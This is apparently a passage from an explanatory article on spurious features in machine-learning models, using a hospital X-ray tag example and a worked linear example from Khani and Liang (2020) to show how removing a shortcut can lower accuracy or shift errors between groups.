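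The engineer can check for this by recalculating the spurious score, the share of predictions that switch when she adds the tag to clean X-rays. She should also compare accuracy on unedited images with and without the tag, within each diagnosis, because a model trained on edited images may have learned to recognise the edits. Plumb and colleagues therefore measured accuracy gaps only on unedited photographs. When a group had too few images, they searched the web until it had at least 30. A hospital may find it much harder to obtain 30 X-rays of arthritic knees without a tag.

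### Removing a feature that was useful

Removing a suppressor, such as a mark that helps a model to correct for a scanner's brightness, can make the model worse. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, prove that removal can do harm even when the spurious feature adds no information at all. The reason is that a model with few training examples can fit them in many ways, and the extra feature affects which way it chooses. In one of their examples, the correct answer depends on three legitimate features, and the spurious feature s is a different combination of the same three:

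y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Among the rules that fit it, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, that rule is 2z₁. With s, it is z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares (2) than one weight of 2 (4). The two rules then give different answers for new cases:

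| New case | Correct answer | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 (so s = 3) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 (so s = −1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing the spurious feature s raises the error from 0 to 2 in the first case and lowers it from 4 to 2 in the second. If the first case is typical of one group of people and the second of another, the repair harms the first group and helps the second. Khani and Liang also prove that removing s is not guaranteed to help even when the data is balanced so that s is unrelated to the correct answer.

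The same study found similar effects in neural networks trained to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature, and to detect toxic comments, with words for identity groups as the spurious features. Removing the spurious features lowered average accuracy, but the change in accuracy for different groups ranged from a 30% increase to a 7% decrease. A version of the method that also learned from unlabelled examples kept roughly the original average accuracy without depending on the spurious feature.

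Even a successful repair can lower the score on a test set that contains the shortcut, so the engineer should compare the old and new models on X-rays where the tag does not predict the diagnosis. If accuracy falls there too, the model has lost something it needed. To find out which patients it now diagnoses less accurately, she has to repeat the comparison for each group, such as older women or people from a particular hospital, even if the group had nothing to do with the original shortcut.

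A model may also replace one shortcut with another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as a spurious feature from the celebrity data, the model became more sensitive to earrings. Retesting for hair colour alone would have made the repair look successful, so the engineer needs to calculate the spurious score for every other signal she has reason to suspect.
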